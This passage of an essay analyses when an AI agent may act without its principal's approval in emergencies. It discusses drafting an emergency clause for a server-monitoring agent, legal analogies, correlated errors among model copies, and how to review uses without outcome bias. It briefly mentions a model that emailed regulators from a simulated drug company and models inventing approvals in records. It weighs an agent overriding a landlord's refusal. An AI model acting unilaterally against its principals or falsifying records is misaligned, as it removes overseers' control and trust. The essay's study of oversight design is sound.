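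The main weakness of a list is that it covers only what its author foresaw. If the tribunal's website fails at 23:40 and the only alternative is an $80 courier, an agent whose list doesn't include couriers can't hire one. Attackers can also learn the triggers and stay below them, for example by encrypting 450 files a minute if the agent reacts at 500. Lists also go out of date. A test server that the agent could safely disconnect last year may now hold a clinic's prescriptions. An expiry date prompts a review, but the company needs a reminder before that date, or its agent may have no authority during an attack.

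Companies will also leave some foreseeable emergencies off the list because each entry takes work. Suppose an entry costs $10,000 to write and test, and would save $250,000 if the emergency happened. The entry is worth preparing only if the emergency has more than a 4% chance of happening before the authorisation expires. A sensible company can therefore leave dozens of unlikely emergencies uncovered.

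### A general standard

A general standard would cover emergencies that nobody thought to list. The company could tell its agent to do what is reasonably necessary to protect the company from serious irreversible harm, much as the Indian Contract Act lets a human agent do what a person of ordinary prudence would do. Suppose a pipe bursts above the server room and the agent sees the humidity rising. Any sensible employee who couldn't reach the manager would shut down the machines under the water, and the standard would let the agent do the same.

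The phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves every difficult judgement to the agent. It has to decide whether there is an emergency, whether anyone can answer in time, what the company would want and what is the least it can do to prevent the harm. If it leans towards finishing its task, small errors in that direction on each question can add up to an action far from what the company meant to allow.

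Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on judgement than OpenAI's document does, which would suit a general standard. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. But Askell and Carlsmith are cautious about letting Claude act alone. In their example, Claude finds evidence partway through a task that the business it is working for is running a large fraud that will hurt thousands of people. Intervening looks right, but Claude would have to judge that the evidence is conclusive, that intervening is the best response, and that the benefit is worth the risk of being wrong.

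Askell and Carlsmith give several reasons for doubting those judgements. Claude often sees only part of a situation, so it may not know about an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. And because Claude works in so many conversations, it could repeat an error many times before anyone corrected it. They prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than act more drastically.

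The fraudsters, like the executives of the simulated drug company, would refuse if Claude asked for approval, whereas the server's manager is just asleep. But Claude could be missing context or being deceived in the server case too.

Askell and Carlsmith also note that stopping for human input can take a lot of time on a long task, so they suggest that Claude find a way to ask without stopping, keep its choices reversible and carry on with other work. They add that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This is good advice for a programming task, but it treats lost time as the main harm of a pause. In the server case, the destruction is already happening, and a pause would delay the step that could end it.

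Under another passage of the constitution, Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The company's approval rule already prohibits disconnection without permission, so an agent that followed the constitution should wait unless the company had written an exception, even though the manager probably wouldn't prohibit disconnection during an attack. Askell and Carlsmith accept that this kind of restraint has drawbacks, including in cases where acting alone would have been right.

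Anthropic and OpenAI take different approaches, but both leave it to the company to provide for emergencies. The company can combine a list with a standard by fixing the steps and leaving the agent some judgement about when to use them. If "shut down a machine" is an approved step, the agent can use it for the burst pipe even though nobody thought of leaks. The agent can't invent a new repair, but the steps stay few enough to test.

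### Many copies of one model

Courts have long let doctors and ships' masters work under a general standard, but these professionals have safeguards that an AI agent lacks. Doctors train for years, need a licence that they can lose, and are liable for their mistakes. Shulman had to pay $20,000 for a transfusion that probably saved Malette's life, and other doctors could learn from the judgment what "reasonable" meant. An AI agent has no licence to lose and no money of its own. A court can make a company pay for what its agent did, which gives the company a reason to test the agent beforehand but doesn't deter the agent when it is deciding whether to act.

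A doctor also treats one patient at a time, and a different doctor might have decided differently. Copies of an AI model are much more alike than doctors are. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to watch their servers, and one night they all install a harmless update that looks a little like ransomware. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of being fooled, about 10 companies would lose their servers for the night, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. If all the agents reasoned identically, there would be a 99% chance that none was fooled and a 1% chance that all 1,000 were.

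Either way, the average is 10 mistaken disconnections, or $500,000 at $50,000 each. But in the second case, the loss is usually nothing and occasionally $50 million in one night. It could be even worse because companies depend on each other. A shop whose own server is down can normally use its payment provider's backup service, but not if the provider's agent has made the same mistake.

Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, since they see different data and have different instructions. A company that looks only at its own agent's record will still miss the problem, because an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred nights looks equally safe at either extreme.

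The model's supplier can count how many agents use their emergency powers within a few minutes, and call its own staff if the number jumps. It should not cancel those powers automatically, because a real attack on many companies would cause the same jump. Companies could also use slightly different waiting times, so that people notice the first mistakes before other agents repeat them. If the attack is real, each extra minute of waiting means losing about $5,000 worth of files.

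Forbidding exceptions doesn't remove this problem. In a real attack on all 1,000 companies, every agent would wait, and every company without someone awake would lose its files. Similar copies do have one advantage over doctors, which is that a developer who finds a mistake can correct all of them at once. (A bad update can spoil all of them at once too.)

### A permission or a duty

A rule that says the agent "may" disconnect the server, rather than "must", creates a permission and not a duty, so an agent that waits never breaks it. This could make the exception useless in practice, because mistaken disconnections are easy to spot and blame on the agent, while files lost because it waited look like the attackers' fault. A developer who trains the model mainly on its visible mistakes may therefore teach it never to use the permission.

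A duty to act in every emergency has the opposite danger, because it gives the agent a reason to act in doubtful cases to avoid blame. The agent is also easier to exploit, since an attacker who can create the right conditions can force it to take a server offline.

A duty to act is therefore reasonable when the company has listed the conditions and the agent can check them independently. The company has already weighed acting against waiting, and the agent should have to act, just as a defibrillator should have to treat its patient. When the agent has to judge for itself whether something is an emergency, a permission is better, because the agent can then hold back if the evidence seems odd. Warning people should be a duty in both cases, because a needless phone call does much less harm than a missed one.

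Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but they put many limits on its intervening to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address. A listed duty fits this view well because the company has asked the agent to act, but a duty to prevent any emergency the agent notices would not.

### When people are in danger and the principal objects

An emergency exception doesn't apply when the principal has answered "no". If only that principal is at risk, the agent should follow the medical cases and accept the refusal, though it can urge the principal to reconsider and ask again if things get worse.

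The rule is much harder to write when the danger is to someone else. Suppose an agent manages the heating in a block of flats, and carbon monoxide alarms go off in two of them at night. The agent rings the landlord. An emergency engineer is expensive, so the landlord tells it to leave the boiler on until morning, by which time the tenants could be dead.

Published rules only partly answer the question. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model should default to inaction when two of its top-level rules conflict, but in this case inaction leaves the boiler burning. The same text forbids a model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. OpenAI relies instead on monitoring and human reviewers, who may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Human review is a sensible way to handle a threat made in a chat, but it is far too slow for an emergency involving gas.

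Anthropic's constitution sets a more useful minimum, which is that Claude should always point users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business that deployed it has said. The heating agent should likewise tell the tenants to leave the building and call for help, even if the landlord would prefer it to keep quiet. The tenants can then decide what to do, and the landlord loses only the ability to keep the danger secret.

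It is harder to say whether the agent may also switch off the boiler. A cold night is a trivial harm compared with a death, and anyone can relight a boiler. But an agent that may overrule its principal whenever it believes lives are at risk will sometimes be wrong, as the model that emailed regulators from a simulated drug company might have been. If the boiler only burns while the agent keeps sending commands, the agent can stop sending them, because nobody is obliged to help poison the tenants. If the boiler runs by itself, the agent should warn everyone and leave it to them to switch the boiler off.

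That distinction will mean little to someone breathing the gas. A much better solution is for the gas sensor to trigger an automatic cut-off in the boiler that the landlord can't cancel. This is also a listed action, but its authority comes from the law or the manufacturer instead of the landlord. Dangerous equipment should have such a cut-off before anyone connects an agent to it.

### A clause for the server

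For its servers, the company could combine a duty for ransomware, which it has foreseen, with a permission for other emergencies, and limit both to the same steps:

> 1. Without approval, the agent may copy files to the reserved storage, block an outside address, pause a program, or disconnect a server for up to four hours. It may spend up to $500. It may take no other step under this clause.
> 2. If two independent monitors report that a program is encrypting a server's files, and neither the backup schedule nor the agent's own log explains it, the agent must ring the manager and both deputies and start copying files. If none of them answers within ten minutes, it must pause the program and disconnect the server. If three independent monitors report the encryption, it must do both immediately.
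> 3. In any other emergency, the agent must ring the same people. If waiting for them would probably do serious irreversible harm, it may take the mildest step in paragraph 1 that is likely to prevent it.
> 4. Once any of them answers, that person decides what the agent does. Until then, the agent may only copy files.
> 5. The agent may not take a step that someone with authority has refused, or that is likely to endanger anyone.
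> 6. The agent must report each step immediately. This clause expires on 30 June 2027.

Suppose that at 03:00 two monitors report encryption, and the schedule and the log show nothing. By the earlier figures, two independent alarms mean about a 27% chance of an attack. The agent rings all three people and starts copying files. At 03:10 nobody has answered, so it must pause the program and disconnect the server. Nearly three times out of four, this will be a mistake that costs $50,000. The company should accept that, because on average disconnecting saves about $337,000 in files (27% of the $1.25 million still at risk) and costs about $37,000 in interrupted work. But if a deputy answers "Looking into it" at 03:04, the agent must leave the server connected and keep copying files.

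On another night, an unfamiliar program is sending customer records to an address the company has never used. Nobody listed data theft, so paragraph 2 doesn't apply. The agent estimates that the last record will be sent in six minutes, and nobody can take the records back afterwards. It rings all three people, and after two minutes none of them has answered. Paragraph 3 then lets it block the address but not disconnect the whole server, because blocking the address is likely to be enough. If the program turns out to belong to a new payroll supplier, the manager can unblock the address in the morning and send the records again. If the program switches to another address, the agent can pause the program. But if the agent decides that the records will only be safe once they are deleted from the server, it may not delete them itself and has to keep ringing.

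## Reporting, reviewing and counting each use

The clause for the server requires the agent to report each step immediately. Suppose it pauses the program and disconnects the machine at 03:10. Nobody approved these steps beforehand, so the company needs a reliable way to check them afterwards.

### Notice, records and handing back control

The agent should send a notice as it acts, to the people it tried to reach and to anyone who will notice the effects. For the server, a notice that the manager could act on while half awake might read: "At 03:10 I paused a program on server 4 and disconnected the server, because the program was encrypting files and nobody had answered. Orders have stopped. Reply RECONNECT to reverse this. Otherwise the server reconnects at 07:10."

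The record is longer, and the agent has to finish its part before anyone knows how the emergency turned out, because an account written the next day can easily be changed to match the outcome.

| What the record covers | Entry for 03:10 | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knew | Two monitors reported encryption, and the backup schedule didn't explain it | The monitors and the stored copy of the schedule |
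| How sure it was | 27% chance of an attack | The agent |
| Whom it tried | The manager and both deputies, with no answer | The paging system |
| What it did | Copied files, paused the program, disconnected the server | The server and the network equipment |
| What it rejected | Waiting longer, with $1.25 million of files still at risk | The agent |

Only two of these entries rely on the agent's word, which matters because a model can invent an approval or a reply. Anthropic found this when it monitored its staff's use of Claude. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, American cybersecurity agencies already urge companies to log what their agents do and make it possible to audit them.

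Once the manager answers, the agent's emergency powers end, even if the emergency continues. The agent should explain what it has changed and what is still running, then wait for instructions. It should not reconnect the server just because it thinks the danger has passed, since the program might start again. If the manager decides the program was a backup, the agent can reconnect the server, restart the backup and delete the spare copies of confidential files.

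Some effects will remain. If a clinic couldn't look up prescriptions for forty minutes, the company should tell it exactly when that was, so that staff can check on the patients they treated then. The woman in hospital needs to know that the agent filed a notice of appeal for her, and the last day she can withdraw it.

### Approval after the event

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* (2016), part of a University of Cologne collection of international business law, gives the usual rule that an unauthorised act doesn't bind the principal unless the principal ratifies it, expressly or through conduct. A ratified act has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

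The company doesn't need to ratify disconnecting the server, because its clause already allowed it. But suppose the agent also hired a security firm for $8,000, although the clause limits it to $500. The company can refuse the contract, unless the company's own words or conduct led the firm to believe the agent could make it. If the manager finds the firm at work at 07:00 and lets it carry on until Friday, the company may have ratified the contract without anyone deciding to. The notice should therefore list every commitment that went beyond the agent's authority.

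A principal can't override someone else's objection by approving the agent's action afterwards. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts. The trial court provisionally rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherits a customer's permission to use the site, though its order is on hold during an appeal. If that reasoning survives, an agent that breaks into a supplier's system to stop an attack can't rely on its own company's approval. A tribunal might likewise refuse to treat the woman's appeal as authorised if she approves it only after the deadline.

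Ratification is also poor evidence that the agent decided well. A company might keep an unauthorised contract because cancelling it would cost more, or because a risky decision happened to turn out well. The agent should not treat ratification as permission to do the same thing next time.

### Who pays for a mistake

Some legal codes are lenient towards people who step in during an emergency. Under section 680 of the German Civil Code (*Agency without specific authorisation*), a volunteer who tries to protect someone from danger is liable only for deliberate harm and gross negligence. Under Article 420 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (*Liability of the agent in general*, 1911), a volunteer is normally liable for negligence, but courts must judge more leniently if the volunteer was averting imminent damage.

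Both codes impose much stricter liability on a volunteer who ignores the principal's wishes. In Germany, a volunteer who should have realised that the principal wouldn't want the help must pay for any damage they cause, even if they were careful. In Switzerland, such a volunteer is liable even for accidents, unless they can prove the accident would have happened anyway. (The Swiss rule doesn't apply if the principal's prohibition was immoral or illegal.) By this standard, an agent that disconnected the payment server against the finance director's standing order could not excuse itself by showing that it did so competently.

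The German code also has a rule for cases like the landlord who wants to leave a dangerous boiler running. The principal's objection is disregarded if, without the volunteer's help, the principal would fail to perform a duty of public interest in time. A neighbour who called an emergency engineer could then claim the cost from the landlord. This narrow exception rests on what the landlord already owes the tenants and doesn't give volunteers a general right to overrule people for their own good.

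An AI agent has no money, so none of these rules can make it pay. Baker McKenzie expects American courts to generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible. A California law enacted in 2025 stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault was theirs. The company that deployed the server agent and the supplier that built it may therefore disagree about their shares of the fault, so they would do better to settle those shares in their contract.

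The case for leniency is weaker for software, because the prospect of paying damages may make a person hesitate to break down a door to rescue a neighbour but doesn't directly deter an agent. It can still affect how the supplier trains the agent. If the supplier had to pay for every mistaken disconnection but not for files lost while the agent waited, it would have a strong reason to train the agent to wait. The company should therefore bear the cost of reasonable mistakes within the clause, since it chose to take that risk. The supplier should bear more of the cost when the agent ignores a refusal or exceeds its limits. This split shouldn't reduce what the clinic's patients can claim, because they never agreed to the clause.

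### Judging the decision without the outcome

Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on what the agent knew at the time. At a 27% chance of an attack, disconnecting is the right decision even though it will usually turn out to be unnecessary. A reviewer who only checks whether there was an attack will therefore condemn most of the uses the company wanted.

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Participants read about a man with a heart condition whose physician decided to operate. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Some participants read that it succeeded and others that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the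 physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The difference persisted even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Doctors do this too. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to judge the care in four written cases. The care was the same in every version of a case, but the doctors read of a bad outcome, a good one or none. These are the shares who called the care adequate in three of the cases:

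| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache that the doctor had treated excellently, the outcome made no significant difference. Outcomes may therefore distort judgement most when the quality of a decision is open to argument, as it usually is when an agent acts on partial evidence.

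Asking reviewers to think harder may not stop the outcome from influencing their judgment. van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 supervisors mark trainee doctors out of 10. They gave the same reasoning an average of 5.25 when the patient did badly and 6.26 when the patient recovered. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6. The supervisors then wrote detailed feedback and marked the trainees again, but the scores did not change significantly.

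Hiding the outcome from reviewers is more promising. The company can give them the record up to 03:10, ask whether disconnection was reasonable, and only then show them what the program was. Everybody in the security team will already know the outcome, so at least one reviewer should come from elsewhere. Reviewers should also see the uses that ended well. Plaum and colleagues point out that investigations tend to follow bad outcomes, so poor care goes unnoticed when the patient recovers. Similarly, an agent's decision to disconnect a server without phoning anyone might go unquestioned if the program really was ransomware.

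Reviewers can still use outcomes from many cases to check the agent's estimates. If the agent gave each of 40 alarms a 27% chance of being an attack and only two were, its estimates are far too high, even though each decision looked reasonable given the estimate.

### How exceptions grow

Even if a company reviews every use properly, the number of uses may still grow each year. Hospitals have had this problem for decades with "break-the-glass" access, which lets a clinician override the normal restrictions on a patient's record. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the override is for true emergencies, the clinician must give a reason, the system must log the access, and somebody must review it later. A company would want much the same controls for its agent.

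In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on overrides of its access controls, and concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Searching the log for misuse was not feasible because it was enormous and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or chosen from a ready-made list. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, explain that when staff can authorise themselves so broadly, the system produces too much data for anyone to easily tell by hand which uses were legitimate.

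Staff may use emergency access often because their normal permissions don't cover their work, rather than because they are snooping. In a master's thesis on Norwegian hospitals, Magnussen and Stavik explain that the systems granted access by job and ward and adapted badly when an employee's hours or tasks changed, so staff used emergency access to do ordinary work. Real misuse is easy to hide among these routine entries. Magnussen and Stavik simulated the auditing of a large hospital's logs and found that a full audit was unfeasible, and that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

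American regulation is a more mixed case. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final, but they can skip this for "good cause", such as a public health emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies had issued 128 (11%) without a prior proposal. Of these, 116 were "interim final" rules, which take effect first and invite comments afterwards, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them.

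Earlier counts were higher. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* report found that 11 of 61 major rules (18%) in 1997 had no prior proposal, and GAO put the share at about 35% for 2003 to 2010. The latest count covers only rules that agencies labelled interim or direct final, so the apparent fall may not be real, but there is no sign of steady growth. Use rose from between two and ten rules a year to 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, then fell back after the pandemic.

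The interim rules were less temporary than their name suggests. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116, but 64 never led to a later final rule. Some of those may no longer have been needed, like the rules for pandemic loans. GAO did not assess whether agencies had good reasons for skipping the proposal. It also notes that an April 2025 presidential memorandum put the good-cause exception to a new use by directing agencies to repeal certain regulations without inviting comments wherever the exception allows it.

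According to LSU Law, the main abuse of the emergency exception in medicine is using it to treat chronically ill patients who can't consent. Routine weekly care for a patient with advanced dementia is not an emergency, and the patient should have a legal guardian who can decide. A company makes the same mistake if it lets its agent use emergency powers every Saturday because nobody answers on weekends, instead of appointing a deputy who works on Saturdays.

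Urgency labels can also become more common, and if every request is marked urgent, reviewers can't tell which to look at first. British police and other public bodies can mark a request for communications data as "Priority 2", which is only for urgent operational needs. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, which authorises these requests, says a growing number carried this label, putting pressure on IPCO's resources.

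A rising count doesn't prove abuse, though. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported that British ministers had approved 80 of 3,059 interception warrants urgently. For 2017, IPCO reported 341 urgent approvals. The two figures may not cover exactly the same warrants. Britain also suffered several terrorist attacks in 2017, so there may have been more emergencies.

### A deadline for the decision

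Hospitals reviewed emergency access late or never, and agencies often left interim rules in place. American rules for emergency surveillance are stricter. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get an order from a secret court before it spies on suspected foreign agents. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the surveillance immediately, but the government must apply to the court within a fixed time.

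The duty to apply remains even if the surveillance is already over. In a 2015 case described by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FBI had stopped collecting the numbers of a telephone's incoming and outgoing calls, but the government still had to apply within seven days if it wanted to use what it had learned. This gives the government a reason to submit its own conduct to review, which is more reliable than counting on someone to read a log.

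Emergency searches became much more common despite the deadline. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*, Attorney General John Ashcroft said in 2003 that he had authorised more than 170 since the attacks of 11 September 2001. His predecessors had authorised 47 in 20 years, so the annual rate rose nearly fiftyfold. Much of the increase presumably reflects a real change in the threat, but civil liberties groups worried that officials were using the process for ordinary criminal cases.

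The time limits have also lengthened. When Congress first allowed emergency physical searches in the 1990s, the government had to notify a judge at the time of the search and apply within 24 hours, as the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006* records. By 2003 the limit for emergency searches was 72 hours, and in the 2015 telephone case the limit was seven days.

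The strictness of the review is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times reported that the court almost always approved emergency requests. In 2005 it approved 2,072 applications of all kinds, substantially modified 61 of them and denied none, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Activity Rises Sharply*. However, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) explains that the court's lawyers examine each application and often telephone about it before a judge rules, so weak applications may be improved or dropped without being counted as denials.

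Even a careful judge depends on the facts in the application. The Los Angeles Times' *Terror Probe Feuds Revealed by Secret Court* (2002) reported that the FBI had given the court false information in more than 75 warrant requests. A deadline ensures that a reviewer sees every use, which the Norwegian hospitals never achieved, but it doesn't ensure that uses are rare or that the evidence is accurate.

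### Keeping the exception small

The company could add five paragraphs to its clause for the server:

> 7. Two reviewers must uphold or reject each use within three working days, before they learn the outcome. Neither may be the manager or a deputy whom the agent tried to reach. If they miss this deadline, the agent loses its powers under paragraph 3 until they decide.
> 8. After three incidents in a calendar month, the agent may only ring people and copy files until a director restores its other powers.
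> 9. If the agent acts against a refusal, fails to ring the people it should, or falsifies a record, it loses all its powers under this clause until the company has found and corrected the cause.
> 10. If the same kind of emergency occurs three times in a year, the company must remove its cause, authorise a response in advance, or decide that the agent should wait.
> 11. Nobody may renew this clause without seeing how often the agent acted, how often it waited, and how many of those decisions the reviewers rejected.

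The manager can't be a reviewer under paragraph 7 because a manager who slept through three calls has reasons to blame the agent, or to approve quickly and forget the matter. Another copy of the agent's model would also be a poor reviewer because it would probably accept the same bad reasoning. The penalty for missing the deadline affects only paragraph 3, which covers unlisted emergencies, so the agent can still stop ransomware under paragraph 2 while the reviewers catch up.

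The cap in paragraph 8 should rarely matter in normal times. If incidents occur independently and the company expects an average of one a month, there will be more than three in only about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. More than three in a month probably means that the alarms are faulty, the agent has started acting too readily, or the company is under sustained attack. During an attack the cap could do real damage, so an attack on ten servers should count as one incident, and a director should be able to lift the cap by telephone, though the company has to accept that the director may not answer.

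Paragraph 9 applies to misuse, not reasonable mistakes. If the agent lost its powers whenever a program turned out to be harmless, it would lose them after most correct disconnections. Yeng and colleagues likewise say that hospitals must check self-authorised access for abuse and follow up clear misuse as a data breach. When several agents use the same model, the company should suspend the power for all of them, because they probably share the fault.

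Paragraph 10 is based on the most hopeful finding in the Norwegian research. When hospital staff gave informative reasons for an override, Rostad and Edsberg could use them to work out what access staff needed and how to provide it without an exception. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) similarly concludes that access rules should follow the way care is actually given. Norwegian guidance, in *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, describes a system that gives staff access to a patient's record based on a decision to treat the patient, rather than on job title alone.

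Suppose the server agent has blocked an unfamiliar address three times, and each time it belonged to a new supplier. The purchasing department needs to send the agent a list of new suppliers, and the emergency rule can stay as it is. If the agent has instead stopped three real thefts of customer records, the company could authorise it in advance to block any unlisted address that receives more than a set number of records. The company should decide this through its ordinary approval process, with tests, because using an exception repeatedly doesn't make it safe.

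The expiry date gives the company an occasion to make these changes. But it achieves little if somebody renews the clause every June without looking at the figures, so paragraph 11 lists the ones they must see.

### What 17 out of 20 shows

Suppose the agent uses its emergency powers 20 times in a year, and reviewers uphold 17 of those uses. An 85% rate seems high enough to renew the clause and perhaps extend it.

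Twenty cases are too few to support much confidence. For 17 upheld out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. This range is calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. An agent whose uses deserved to be upheld only 62% of the time would still have 17 or more upheld in about one year out of 40. An agent with a true rate of 97% would have 17 or fewer upheld about as rarely. The company therefore can't tell whether it has an excellent agent or one that is wrong nearly four times in ten.

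If 170 of 200 uses were upheld, the rate would still be 85%, but the interval would narrow to between 79% and 90%. A company should not want 200 emergencies, so it has to rely mainly on staged tests and use the real cases to check them. Even the wide interval is optimistic, because it assumes that the cases are independent and the reviewers are right. An agent may make the same mistake repeatedly, and the reviewers may miss it each time.

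More seriously, the figure leaves out the emergencies in which the agent waited. Suppose the agent raised 50 alarms during the year that nobody answered within ten minutes. It acted on 20 and waited on 30. The reviewers examine the 30 in the same way, without knowing the outcomes, and decide that the agent should have acted on ten.

| | Agent acted | Agent waited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It should have acted | 17 | 10 | 27 |
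| It should have waited | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The agent acted in only 17 of the 27 cases that called for it, or 63%. The ten times it wrongly waited may also have cost much more than the three times it wrongly acted. If the chance of an attack was 27% each time it wrongly waited, then by the earlier figures, disconnecting the server would have saved about $300,000 on average, net of the interrupted work, so the ten waits cost about $3 million. If the chance was 2% each time it wrongly acted, each disconnection cost about $24,000 more than it could be expected to save, or $72,000 for all three.

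A company that looked only at the 85% would probably make the agent more cautious. That could easily raise the rate to 100%, because an agent that acts only in the five most obvious emergencies will have all five upheld. But that agent would also have waited in the other 22 cases that called for action.

Cases where the agent waited are harder to find than uses of the exception because the agent has nothing to report. The reviewers should start with the paging system's list of unanswered requests, which is short and which the agent can't edit. They should also take a random sample of the alarms that the agent dismissed without alerting anyone, though if only 2% of those were attacks, a sample of 60 would contain none about 30% of the time. Neither source will include emergencies that the agent never noticed. To find those, the company has to work backwards from its losses, such as files that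 staff had to restore or missed deadlines, and ask whether the agent could have prevented them.
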